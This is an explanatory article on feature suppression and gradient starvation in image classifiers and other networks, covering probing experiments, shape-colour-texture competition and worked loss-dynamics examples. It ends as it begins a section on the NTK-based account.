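# Feature suppression and gradient starvation when several genuine features each predict a label

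## What it means for several features to predict one label

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, such as "car" or "cat". It learns from pictures that people have labelled, but the labels do not record which part of a picture justifies them. Often any one of several parts is enough to predict the label. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give the example of a car, which can be recognized by its headlights, wheels or windows alone. A typical photograph of a car shows all three, so a network that has learned only the wheels will label most such photographs correctly. It may fail, however, on a car photographed from the front, with its headlights visible and its wheels hidden.

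Networks often rely on one feature that predicts a label and neglect others that would have worked as well. This is called feature suppression. One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early shrinks the error signal from which the network would have learned the others. Feature suppression differs from the better-known problem of networks relying on coincidental patterns in their dataset, because it involves genuine features, such as a car's wheels, that aren't specific to one dataset.

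### Features, genuine and spurious

A feature here is a property one can compute from the input, such as an object's colour, its shape, or whether a wheel is visible. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a feature as a function from inputs to values, and call it task-relevant if it takes exactly as many values as there are classes. In their example of handwritten digits printed in red or green, colour takes the value 0 or 1, and so does the digit (0 if it is below five, 1 otherwise). The definition does not refer to a network, so colour is a feature of a picture whether or not any network detects it.

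A feature is genuine if its link to the label also holds outside the training data, and spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A common example of a spurious feature is the background in photographs of cows and camels. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier that relies on the background can do well on most photographs but fail on one of a cow in a desert.

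It is unclear how far "outside the training data" extends. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers used the word "spurious". The most common meaning, in 44% of the papers, was a failure to generalize. Only 4% used a causal definition, although that is the standard one in statistics. A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense and still generalize. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious. But it is stable enough to predict from, so it is genuine by the definition given here. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation survives every conceivable change of distribution, so a feature is only "genuine" within some range of circumstances, which is usually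 left unstated. For wheels and cars, that range is wide enough for the term to be useful.

### Present, represented, used

Three questions about a feature are easy to confuse: whether it is present in the input, whether the network represents it, and whether the network uses it.

A feature that is present in the data may or may not be represented in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. To test for representation, researchers freeze the network and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature's value from the activations. The probe's accuracy on inputs held back from its training is the feature's decodability. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why this tests more than presence. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key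 can make little use of it. Similarly, an object's shape is already in the pixels, and a network does useful work when it puts the shape into a form that a simple classifier can read. High accuracy therefore means that the feature is accessible to that kind of probe. Low accuracy is ambiguous, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it. Probes have other pitfalls, which matter a good deal when researchers measure how much of a suppressed feature survives.

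A network uses a feature to the extent that its output changes when the feature changes and the others stay fixed or become uninformative. Probing cannot establish this, because the probe is trained separately from the network. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that a good probe score shows a correlation between the activations and a property without showing that the property plays any part in the network's predictions.

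*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows how much the information a probe can decode may differ from the information a network uses. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. This type of network divides a picture into patches and keeps a separate set of activations for each. In the final layers, a probe on the patches that held objects could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same kind of swap changed the answer. The network was small and the task artificial, but the result shows that neither decodability nor use generally implies the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes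 this distinction one of five principles for research on what networks compute, and recommends removing or altering the information to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

A network can use a feature without error even when that feature explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right on every test input. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations of the second-to-last layer, and the hard one explained around 5%. "Weakly represented" can thus mean that a feature explains a small share of the variance or that it is hard to decode, and one does not imply the other.

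Suppression means that a network represents or uses a predictive feature less than it would without the competing feature. Some experiments use another baseline. For example, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, call a feature suppressed when it is less decodable after training than it was from the same network's random starting weights. A feature that becomes more decodable during training is not suppressed by their definition, but it is by the first if it would have become even more decodable without the competing feature.

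### Three ways for features to share a label

How much a network loses by ignoring a feature depends on how the features jointly relate to the label. The simplest relation is redundancy, where each feature is enough by itself to predict the label on the training data. For example, wheels and windows are redundant in photographs that show a whole car from the side. A network that ignores the windows performs just as well in training and on new photographs of the same kind. It does worse only when the wheels are hidden or misleading.

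Imperfect cues behave differently. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and each of two features equals y·μ plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generate synthetic data in this way. They call the chance that a feature's sign matches the label its predictivity, and in this set-up predictivity equals Φ(μ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. A predictivity of 90% requires μ ≈ 1.28. If the noise in the two features is independent, the best rule is to add them and take the sign. The sum is centred on 2μ·y, or 2.56·y, and its noise has standard deviation √2, or 1.41, so the rule is right with probability

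Φ(2.56 / 1.41) = Φ(1.81) ≈ 96.5%.

On ordinary test data, a network that ignores one of the cues misclassifies 10% of inputs, while one that sums both cues could misclassify only 3.5%. The difference comes from the 18% of inputs on which the cues predict opposite labels. A single cue is right on half of those inputs. The sum has the same sign as whichever cue is further from zero, and is right on about 86% of them.

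The gain from combining cues shrinks as their noise becomes more correlated. Hermann and colleagues give the noise in their two features a correlation of 0.6. With that correlation, the best achievable accuracy from two 90% cues is about 92.4%. The gain also depends on the cues being graded. If each cue were only a plus or a minus, there would be no way to break a tie when they disagreed, and two independent 90% cues together would do no better than one.

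Finally, a label may need all of its features at once. The standard case is exclusive-or (XOR), where the label is +1 exactly when one of two switches is on and the other is off. Either switch alone predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so a network can reach low training error only by using both or memorizing the examples. XOR is still relevant here because its result can serve as one feature among several. Hermann and Lampinen built inputs of 32 binary digits in which the first half carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract and the second half carried one that requires an XOR. Either feature could be used to predict the label.

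Partial information decomposition gives these relations formal names, which don't exactly match the everyday words. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) splits the information that two variables give about a third into parts that are unique to one variable, redundant between them, or synergistic, meaning available only from the pair. Two copies of the label are purely redundant, and XOR is purely synergistic. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to spurious and genuine features. Under its definition, a feature has unique information only if no processing of the other feature could reproduce its relation to the label. Neither of the two 90% cues has unique information in this sense, because both relate to the label in the same way, so the whole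 improvement from 90% to 96.5% counts as synergy. A network can therefore lose accuracy by dropping a feature that has no unique information.

Real data contain a mix of these relations. Wheels and headlights are redundant in a set of side views of cars, but they become imperfect cues once the set includes enough cars seen from the front or back.

### What the training signal contains

Nothing so far explains why a network would neglect a good feature. For that one has to look at the quantity that training reduces. A classifier with two classes computes a single number f for each input, the logit, and then converts it to a probability: 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for the label +1, and the remainder for −1. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which *Gradient Starvation* (2020) writes, for labels of +1 and −1, as

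L = log(1 + e^(−y·f)).

The loss is small when f is large and has the same sign as y. Training proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter θ of the network a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one example, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = −y · q · ∂f/∂θ, where q = 1/(1 + e^(y·f)).

The factor q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. When the network is undecided on an example, q is 0.5. When it gives the right answer a probability of 99%, q is 0.01, and for the same ∂f/∂θ the example's gradient is a fiftieth as large. q matters for suppression because it depends on the whole logit. If the network becomes confident about a photograph by detecting the wheels, the smaller q scales down that photograph's gradient for every parameter, including those that might have come to detect headlights.

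A network that relies on one cue that is right 90% of the time misclassifies a tenth of its training examples. Those examples keep a large q and continue to push the network towards the second cue, unless it memorizes them one by one. When the features are redundant, no misclassified examples are left to push the network towards the second feature.

Suppose a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has two redundant features, each equal to the label y in every example. Then y·f = w₁ + w₂, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 2.5 and 2.5 all give the same loss, about 0.007. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and stay equal, so the vanishing signal alone does not make them unequal. Something else must do so, whether the network's architecture, its random starting weights or a difference between the features.

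The same reasoning applies if x₁ is genuine and x₂ spurious. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of birds photographed in nature, where either the bird or the background is often enough to predict the label. If both predict it equally well in the training data, we need other information to know that the label refers to the bird. A general rule such as "prefer shape to colour" is not enough, because the opposite preference would be sensible for traffic signs. Accuracy on held-out data of the same kind does not help, since models relying on either feature can score well on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that a training procedure sensitive only to such accuracy chooses arbitrarily among the models that score well.

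The training loss does not depend on whether a feature will keep predicting the label later, so a mechanism that favours a background over a bird during training could equally favour wheels over headlights. Experiments on spurious cues, which make up much of the literature, can therefore bear on genuine features too. The results transfer only partly, though. In Waterbirds, a widely used dataset, most waterbirds appear over water but some appear over land, so the background is an imperfect cue and the exceptions provide a training signal that truly redundant features would not. Researchers also usually score a remedy on such data by its accuracy on the rarest combinations, which favours networks that ignore the background, whereas the aim with genuine features is to keep them all.

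### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why a network relies on one feature more than another. The first, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation, is that the feature the network learns soonest drives q towards zero and so removes the signal for the rest. Hermann and colleagues stress availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature regardless of its predictivity, and find that a network can rely on a more available feature even when it is less predictive. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the random starting weights determine which of several equally good features a network learns, so two networks trained on the same photographs may rely on different parts of the car. The fourth explanation is that the network does learn the neglected features, and only its last layer, which turns activations into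 logits, gives them too little weight. A 2022 result from Kirichenko and colleagues, summarized by Halder and colleagues, supports this explanation by showing that retraining the last layer on balanced data is enough to mitigate reliance on a spurious cue.

Some of these accounts are compatible. An easily extracted feature is likely to be learned early, and could then starve the others of gradient. But if starvation is severe, a probe should recover little more about the neglected features than it would from the untrained network, whereas if the fault is in the last layer, it should recover them largely intact.

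## What networks represent when two features both predict the label

All four explanations have to account for the same experiments. In 2020 Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as an object's shape and its colour, each determined the label. They then used probes to measure how well each feature could be decoded from the trained networks. One was always substantially more decodable than the other. In some networks the weaker feature was less decodable after training than it had been from the random starting weights, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

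### Images with adjustable features

Nobody knows exactly how strongly each feature in ordinary photographs predicts the label, so Hermann and Lampinen generated their own images. Each picture in their Trifeature dataset shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The object is placed at random and tilted by up to 45 degrees either way, and its texture is tilted separately. The dataset has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images, but each network trained on only a few thousand.

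The researchers trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), to sort images into seven classes. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters. In the simplest version of the task, one feature determined the class and the other two were unrelated to it. The test images contained values of the other features that were absent from the training images. For example, a colour classifier might be tested on squares, triangles and circles after training only on other shapes, so it could do well only if it recognized colour regardless of shape. The researchers repeated this with five different choices of held-back values.

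Each probe was a single linear layer trained on the activations of one of the network's upper layers. Hermann and Lampinen state in their appendix that they trained and validated the probes on images in which the features were uncorrelated, even when the network itself had learned from correlated ones. A high score for shape therefore reflects shape. If every triangle in the probe's training images had been red, a probe for shape could have succeeded by reading colour, even in a network that had lost shape. Hermann and Lampinen also tried 36 combinations of training settings for the probes and kept the best, which makes it less likely that a low score comes from a badly trained probe. They did not probe the earlier layers, so a feature that is hard to decode in their results may have been easier to decode there.

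### Training on a single feature

Even before training, the probes could decode all three features with accuracy above 14.3%, the rate expected from guessing among seven values. They decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape was the next easiest to decode, and texture was the hardest. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar result with a second set of images, in which small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger, different letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy was about 25% for ResNet-50. Random weights therefore seem to preserve much of an image's content in a form that a simple classifier can read.

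Training then made the target feature more decodable, unless it was already at 100%, and made the other features, which were unrelated to the label, less decodable than in the untrained network. Probes could still decode these irrelevant features at better than chance, though less well in AlexNet's later layers.

### Two features that are each sufficient

In the main experiment, Hermann and Lampinen paired the values of two features so that, for example, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. The pairing was arbitrary, but it held in all 4,900 training images and in the validation images, so neither feature was spurious by the definition used here. The third feature carried no information about the label. They tested shape with colour and shape with texture, but not colour with texture.

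| Features that predict the label | Network | More decodable after training | Where the other fell below the untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | AlexNet | Colour | Last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer |
| Shape and texture | AlexNet | Shape | Last convolutional layer |
| Shape and colour | ResNet-50 | Colour | Layer after the final pooling step |
| Shape and texture | ResNet-50 | Shape | None reported |

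The features rank in the same order of decodability as they did in the untrained networks. Shape is the most informative case, because it was the more decodable feature in one pair and the less decodable in the other. When shape alone determined the label, the same two architectures represented it very well in every layer that the researchers probed. When colour also determined the label, shape became considerably less decodable than colour, and in some layers less decodable than before training. Shape was therefore suppressed under both definitions, relative to the untrained network and relative to a network for which colour was uninformative. A shortage of training images cannot explain the difference, because the networks trained on shape alone had fewer images (3,430).

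Colour is easier to recognize than shape because a classifier can read it directly from the pixel values. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper argued that the results were predictable, since difficulty alone would put colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. Difficulty explains that order, but it doesn't by itself explain why shape becomes less decodable when colour also predicts the label, since the shapes are just as hard to recognize either way. Another reviewer asked for a comparison of two equally easy features, which the paper lacks. Without it, we can't tell whether a network would keep both or still drop one. On Allen-Zhu and Li's account, it would drop one at random.

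These experiments measured what the image classifiers represented, not which of the two features they used. Jarvers and Neumann (2024) tested which features networks used in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, with images of simple objects on a grey background. In one of their four datasets, the first class consisted of horizontal rectangles in red or blue and the second of vertical rectangles in green or magenta, so either orientation or colour was enough to tell the classes apart. After training the networks, they tested them on images with only one of the features, such as grey rectangles or coloured squares, and on images where the two features indicated different classes.

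All four standard networks tested, including ResNet-50 and two kinds of vision transformer, relied on colour, or on the direction of stripes in the datasets that used texture. They scored at or near 100% on colour or texture alone and about 50%, which is chance, on shape alone. On images where shape conflicted with the other feature, they gave the answer that matched the shape almost 0% of the time. These averages over ten training runs from different random weights are so extreme that the individual runs can hardly have differed much. If the choice of feature had been random, some of the runs should have relied on shape.

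Jarvers and Neumann also trained networks on the shapes alone, which helps distinguish suppression from an inability to learn shape. Small convolutional networks reached nearly 100%, so they could learn the shapes, and the presence of colour or texture had kept most of them from doing so. Some other architectures failed to learn the shapes even without a competing feature, so their neglect of shape in the main experiment is not evidence of suppression. One small network used both features. Its units competed with their neighbours for activation, which damped the response to uniform areas, and it scored 86.5% on grey rectangles after training on coloured ones. Architecture can therefore affect how much a network uses a feature that others neglect, at least on images this simple.

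### Partly correlated features

Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often two features matched, from 10% of images, which amounts to no correlation, to 90%. One of them, the target, still determined the label in every image. Over most of this range, the other feature's decodability stayed at or below its level in the untrained network, and it was roughly the same whether the feature was uncorrelated with the label or agreed with it in most images. The feature was slightly more decodable than before training only at 90%.

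Training always made the target feature more decodable, even when the other feature matched it in 90% of images, which left about 490 mismatches among the 4,900 training images. When the two features match in every image, a perfectly predictive feature can become less decodable than it was before training. A small share of mismatches may therefore be enough to make a network learn a feature, so results from datasets like Waterbirds may understate how much a network neglects a fully redundant one.

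### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In the image experiments, a network that had learned the target could get every answer right. Hermann and Lampinen also used the strings of 32 binary digits described earlier to study the case where no feature is perfect and the more reliable one is harder to extract. The easy feature was which of two groups of digits contained the 1s, and the hard one was the XOR of two digits in the other half. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy one matched it 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. For each setting, they trained five small networks on 256 examples and tested them on 512. To measure how much the networks used one feature, they made the other uninformative in the test data.

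When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the networks relied on the hard one. But they already relied more on the easy feature when it was right 80% of the time, even though it was still less reliable than the hard one. This lowers their accuracy on new data, where following only the hard feature gives 90% accuracy and following only the easy one gives 80%.

Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it had no relation to the label, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it. Because a linear probe might be too weak to decode an XOR, the researchers also trained nonlinear probes on a larger set of 2,048 examples. These did slightly better, but the hard feature's decodability still fell sharply as the easy one became more predictive.

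Probes could read individual digits more accurately than their XOR. Accuracy on a single digit was about 80%, even in the half of the input whose feature was not predictive. If a probe read both digits of the XOR that well, with independent errors, it would get the XOR right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A feature that depends on a combination of inputs can therefore be largely lost while each input is still fairly easy to read.

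Networks can come to rely less on the feature they learn first as training continues. Hermann and Lampinen tracked networks trained on data in which an easy feature predicted the label correctly 65% of the time and a hard one 90%. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one no better than chance. Early in training, the networks' use of the easy feature and its decodability both rose quickly. Both then declined as the networks learned the hard feature, but stayed above chance. Even though the easy feature was wrong on about a third of the training examples, the networks' answers matched the hard feature less than 80% of the time.

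A network can also learn both features. Hermann and Lampinen trained some networks to output both, which gave each feature its own training signal. They compared these with the other networks by measuring how dissimilar each network's activations were for every pair of inputs, then correlating these dissimilarities between networks. The networks that output both features closely resembled those that had learned only the easy one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) later documented this imbalance in more detail. On the images, the correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape but only 0.41 between two trained on texture. Networks thus seem to represent a harder feature in more varied ways, which makes it easier to miss when researchers compare whole representations.

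### How far the order depends on the images

Networks favoured shape over texture in Trifeature, but texture over shape in the images of Jarvers and Neumann. The Trifeature result also seemed to conflict with a well-known 2019 result by Geirhos and colleagues, who tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks usually classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. One NeurIPS reviewer took the conflict as a sign that the Trifeature task might be too simple.

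A more likely reason is that "shape" and "texture" can each be easy or hard, depending on how an image presents them. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on classes that each combined two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. Each feature belonged to only one class in a dataset, so either was enough to identify the class. They then showed the network combinations of features from different classes and recorded which feature determined its answer. Among the ten features (four colours, three shapes and three textures), those that covered more pixels determined the answer more often, whatever their type. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed.

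Wolff and Wolff applied the same idea to the cat-and-elephant pictures, in which the texture covers the whole image but the shape occupies only part of it. With the original pictures, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21% of the cases where it followed either cue. This rose to 66% when they masked the texture outside the object's outline, and to 88% when they also halved the object's size. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticizes the original test on related grounds, and also for forcing a choice between shape and texture and leaving out colour. It instead measures how well networks classify images after texture, shape or colour cues are removed.

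The ranking of colour, shape and texture is therefore unlikely to carry over from Trifeature to photographs. In photographs, one feature may still gain at the expense of another, and the untrained network may still give some indication of which. The availability explanation is an attempt to identify what makes a feature easy in the first place. Wolff and Wolff come close to providing the missing comparison of equally easy features, since they found no overall preference for colour, shape or texture among features of similar size. But they averaged their results over five training runs, and the average would look the same whether every network used both features or each network settled on one at random.

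### Larger datasets and transformers

The binary experiment is seriously limited by having only 256 examples. If the easy feature is right 80% of the time, it fails on only about 51 of them, which a network could memorize instead of learning the hard feature. Paren (2026, *Sometimes less is more*) tested a similar competition between features with up to several hundred times as much data, and compared simple fully connected networks with a small GPT-type transformer. Both features were parities, which extend XOR to more digits. Each one depends on whether a hidden half of its digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and longer strings are harder to learn. One feature had 8 digits and was right 85% of the time. The other varied from 6 to 12 digits and was right between 50% and 100% of the time.

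With 80,000 or more training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case, even when it was the longer one. This suggests that the reliance on a less predictive feature in 2020 was partly due to scarce data. The comparison is not exact, because neither of Paren's features was linear. Paren also arranged the data so that the less reliable feature was wrong whenever the more reliable one was, so combining them had no benefit. If two features are fully redundant, even a large dataset contains no examples where they disagree.

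More data did not always help, even when there were exceptions. In another experiment, Paren combined five short parities, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. A majority vote of the five weak features is correct about 68% of the time, so a network can be much more accurate if it uses the perfect one. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost completely but had difficulty using the perfect feature once it had ten or more digits (14 or more if the weak features had only two digits). With an unlimited supply of new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformer often did worse. In general, the transformer did better than the fully connected networks with unreliable features and worse with long ones. It had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause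 of these differences.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found a related weakness in transformers trained on strings in which some digits had been flipped at random. The transformers often learned a simpler function than the one that had produced the labels. This function was nearly as accurate as possible on the noisy strings but failed on clean ones. The choice was between two functions of the same digits, not two features, but the result agrees with Paren's finding that transformers lean strongly towards what is simple to compute.

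Before training, vision transformers also resemble the older convolutional networks. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, showed untrained transformers 16 objects in four shapes and four colours, and found that the activations grouped the objects by colour. They then trained the transformers on unlabelled video from head-mounted cameras to produce similar activations for frames close together in time. All but the smallest transformer came to group the objects by shape. The feature that is most prominent at the start can therefore become less prominent than another if the training task favours the other. Here the task favoured shape because the video showed the same objects from many angles and the researchers randomly altered the colours in 80% of the training images. A label that colour and shape predict equally well does not favour shape in this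 way.

Paren's results and those of Jarvers and Neumann show that transformers can also fail to use a predictive feature, but neither study measured decodability. The finding that such a feature can become less decodable than it was in the untrained network still comes from AlexNet and ResNet-50.

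## The view that the first feature learned removes the training signal for the rest

Hermann and Lampinen's networks represented shape very well when shape alone determined the label, and much less well when colour determined it too. Gradient starvation would explain this, because once a network can classify its training images by colour, little error signal is left for learning shape. In models small enough to solve by hand, this effect can be large, but it depends heavily on how the network connects its inputs to its output and on when training stops.

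### Two features that always agree

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and two features predict it perfectly, x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y. The features are redundant, but the first is twice as large. We call this size the feature's strength. We train a logistic regression classifier, which is a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with the cross-entropy loss, using gradient descent with very small steps and both weights starting at zero.

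Every example has the same value of y·f, 2w₁ + w₂, so the model gives the wrong answer the same probability, q, on every example. Gradient descent raises w₁ at the rate 2q and w₂ at the rate q, so w₁ is always twice w₂. The first feature contributes 2w₁ = 4w₂ to y·f and the second contributes w₂, so their shares of the logit are 80% and 20% throughout training. A feature's share is proportional to the square of its strength because its weight and its input are both proportional to its strength.

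When the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, y·f equals ln 99, or about 4.60. The second feature supplies a fifth of this, 0.92. If we now set x₁ to zero, the model has only the second feature to go on, and its probability for the right answer falls to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.92)) ≈ 71.5%.

With only the first feature, it would be 97.5%.

Part of this gap would exist without competition, since a weak feature is slower to learn anyway. With both features, u = y·f grows at the rate 5q = 5/(1 + e^u), so e^u + u = 1 + 5t, where t is the training time. The model gives the right answer a probability of 99% at t ≈ 20.5. With the second feature alone, e^u + u = 1 + t, so after the same time u is about 2.92 and the probability is 95%. Training with the stronger feature present therefore lowers the probability the model gives the right answer using only the weaker feature from 95% to 71.5%.

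### Why separate paths make it worse

The imbalance is far greater in a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each feature by two weights, so that f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. This network can represent the same functions as logistic regression, but it learns them differently because the gradient for each weight in a pair is proportional to the other weight.

Suppose a and b start equal in each path, and write p for their product. For a feature of strength s, the product grows at the rate 2·s·q·p. It grows in proportion to its current size, so an early lead widens. If T is the total of q over the training time and both products start at p₀, then

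p₁ = p₀·e^(4T) and p₂ = p₀·e^(2T), which means p₁ = p₂² / p₀.

With p₀ = 0.001, y·f is 2p₁ + p₂ = 2000p₂² + p₂. Setting this to 4.60 gives p₂ ≈ 0.048, about 1% of the logit. Using the weaker feature alone, the model gives the right answer a probability of 51%, barely above chance. Larger starting weights reduce the effect, and smaller ones increase it. The probability is 61% with p₀ = 0.1, and 50.04% if each individual weight starts at 0.001, so that p₀ is a millionth.

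| Model, trained to 99% on both features | Weaker feature's share of the logit | Stronger feature alone | Weaker feature alone | Weaker feature alone, if trained as long without the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20% | 97.5% | 71.5% | 95% |
| Separate two-layer paths (p₀ = 0.001) | 1% | 99% | 51% | 93% |

Depth alone does not cause this. In a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer, every hidden unit receives both features. The gradient for a unit's weight on x₁ is 2q times the unit's output weight, and the gradient for its weight on x₂ is q times the same output weight. Each unit's incoming weights therefore change in the ratio 2 to 1, as in logistic regression. As the output weights grow, learning speeds up by the same factor for both features. Once the weights have grown well beyond their small starting values, the shares are again 80% and 20%. *A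 Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) plots how the weights evolve in fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks, including classification runs from starting scales of 0.01, 0.5 and 1.

The same contrast matters for networks that combine several modalities, such as images and text. Deep linear networks with two modalities can go through a unimodal phase, in which the output depends on only one of them. This phase lasts longer when the network combines the modalities at a deeper layer. In a network with more parameters than needed to fit its data, a long unimodal phase can leave a permanent bias towards one modality. These results extend to some nonlinear networks.

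Practical systems show a similar bias. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) notes that researchers have seen networks rely on only some of their modalities under many methods of combining them. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tracked gradient sizes during training on the Grocery dataset, where the visual modality was the weaker one. When all signals had to pass through a shared network, the visual gradient shrank rapidly. A bypass around the shared network made the visual gradient larger at first, but it still shrank early because the dominant modality quickly reduced the shared error. Adding a separate training objective sustained the learning of the individual modalities.

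A fading gradient is weak evidence by itself, since gradients also fade when a network has learned a feature well. The effect of the separate objective is stronger evidence, because it suggests that there was still something to learn. The first two results also suggest that the signal weakened on its way through the shared network, which is a different cause from the shared error.

It is unclear which of the small models better describes how an image classifier learns colour and shape. If different filters detect them, the classifier may behave more like the model with separate paths. If the same filters respond to both, it may behave more like the fully connected network, with its milder sharing.

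### A feature that appears in only some examples

In the worked example, one feature is stronger because its values are larger. A feature can also have an advantage because it is more common. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed this case in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their model, every example of one class contains a feature x₁, but only a fraction λ also contains a feature x₂. Neither feature appears in the other class, so x₂ is a perfect indicator whenever it is present. For example, x₂ could be headlights, which are visible in only some photographs of cars.

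The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The proof assumes that each unit responds to only one class from the start, so the analysis can follow a single unit. Let α measure how strongly its incoming weights respond to x₁, β how strongly they respond to x₂, and z its output weight. An example with only x₁ has the logit zα and one with both features has z(α + β). Write q₁ and q₁₂ for the probability of the wrong answer in the two cases. The responses then grow at the rates

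α′ = λ·z·q₁₂ + (1 − λ)·z·q₁ and β′ = λ·z·q₁₂.

The network is more confident when both features are present, so q₁ is at least as large as q₁₂. Replacing q₁ with q₁₂ in the first equation shows that α′ is at least z·q₁₂, which equals β′/λ. The common feature therefore always grows at least 1/λ times as fast as the rare one. If β is no more than λα at the start, β never exceeds λα. An appendix shows that relaxing this condition makes little difference when the starting weights are small.

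Suppose training stops when the network gives the right answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on every example of the class. At that point zα = ln((1 − δ)/δ), so the logit for an example with only x₂ is at most λ times as large. For λ = 0.1 and a confidence of 99.99%, that is 0.1 × 9.21 = 0.92, and the network gives an example containing only the rare feature a probability of at most 72%. At 99% confidence the limit is 61%. (The first figure matches the one from logistic regression above only by coincidence.)

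The shrinking error signal does not produce this limit. Even if q were the same for every example, α would grow exactly 1/λ times as fast as β because x₁ appears more often, and the rare feature would end up at the limit. Starvation pushes it below the limit because only examples with both features train the network on x₂, and those examples have the smaller q. In a one-layer version of the model that starts from zero, solving the equations numerically gives about 66%. Most of the deficit therefore comes from the feature's rarity combined with the decision to stop training.

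Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They compressed the brightness values of every cat picture into the lower half of the range, from 0 to 127, and those of every dog picture into the upper half. They trained a network similar to VGG16, a standard convolutional architecture, without regularization. It classified the altered training and test pictures with 100% accuracy, but scored 43.2% on unaltered test pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

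They concluded that brightness, which is present in every picture, had starved less common features such as whiskers. The experiment shows that the network's answers depended on brightness rather than on the animals. But average brightness is also much easier to compute than the outline of a dog, so the network may have relied on it partly for that reason, and not only because it is common. The experiment also does not show that the network failed to learn the other features. The network might have represented them but given them too little weight to overcome an unfamiliar brightness. The researchers did not probe its activations to find out.

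Brightness was spurious here, but the mechanism would be the same for a genuine feature. The paper suggests that starvation can be useful, since a network that concentrates on common features is less likely to learn the peculiarities of individual examples. It is harmful when a rare but informative feature appears by itself, because the network may not have learned to use it.

### Starvation as a property of the trained network

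Pezeshki and colleagues gave a more general account in *Gradient Starvation*, which studies very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime, the weights move so little that the logit is approximately a linear function of them. The network then behaves like logistic regression on a large set of fixed inputs, which are the derivatives of the logit with respect to each parameter at initialization.

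"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines features using the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters at initialisation. It arranges these derivatives in a table with one row for each training example, multiplies each row by the example's label y, and applies singular value decomposition. This splits the table into perpendicular directions, each with a strength s. Each of these directions is a feature, so a feature is not a property such as colour or shape. For each example, a number u measures how much of the feature it contains. The network's response to a feature is the sum, over all examples, of u times y·f, where f is the network's output for that example.

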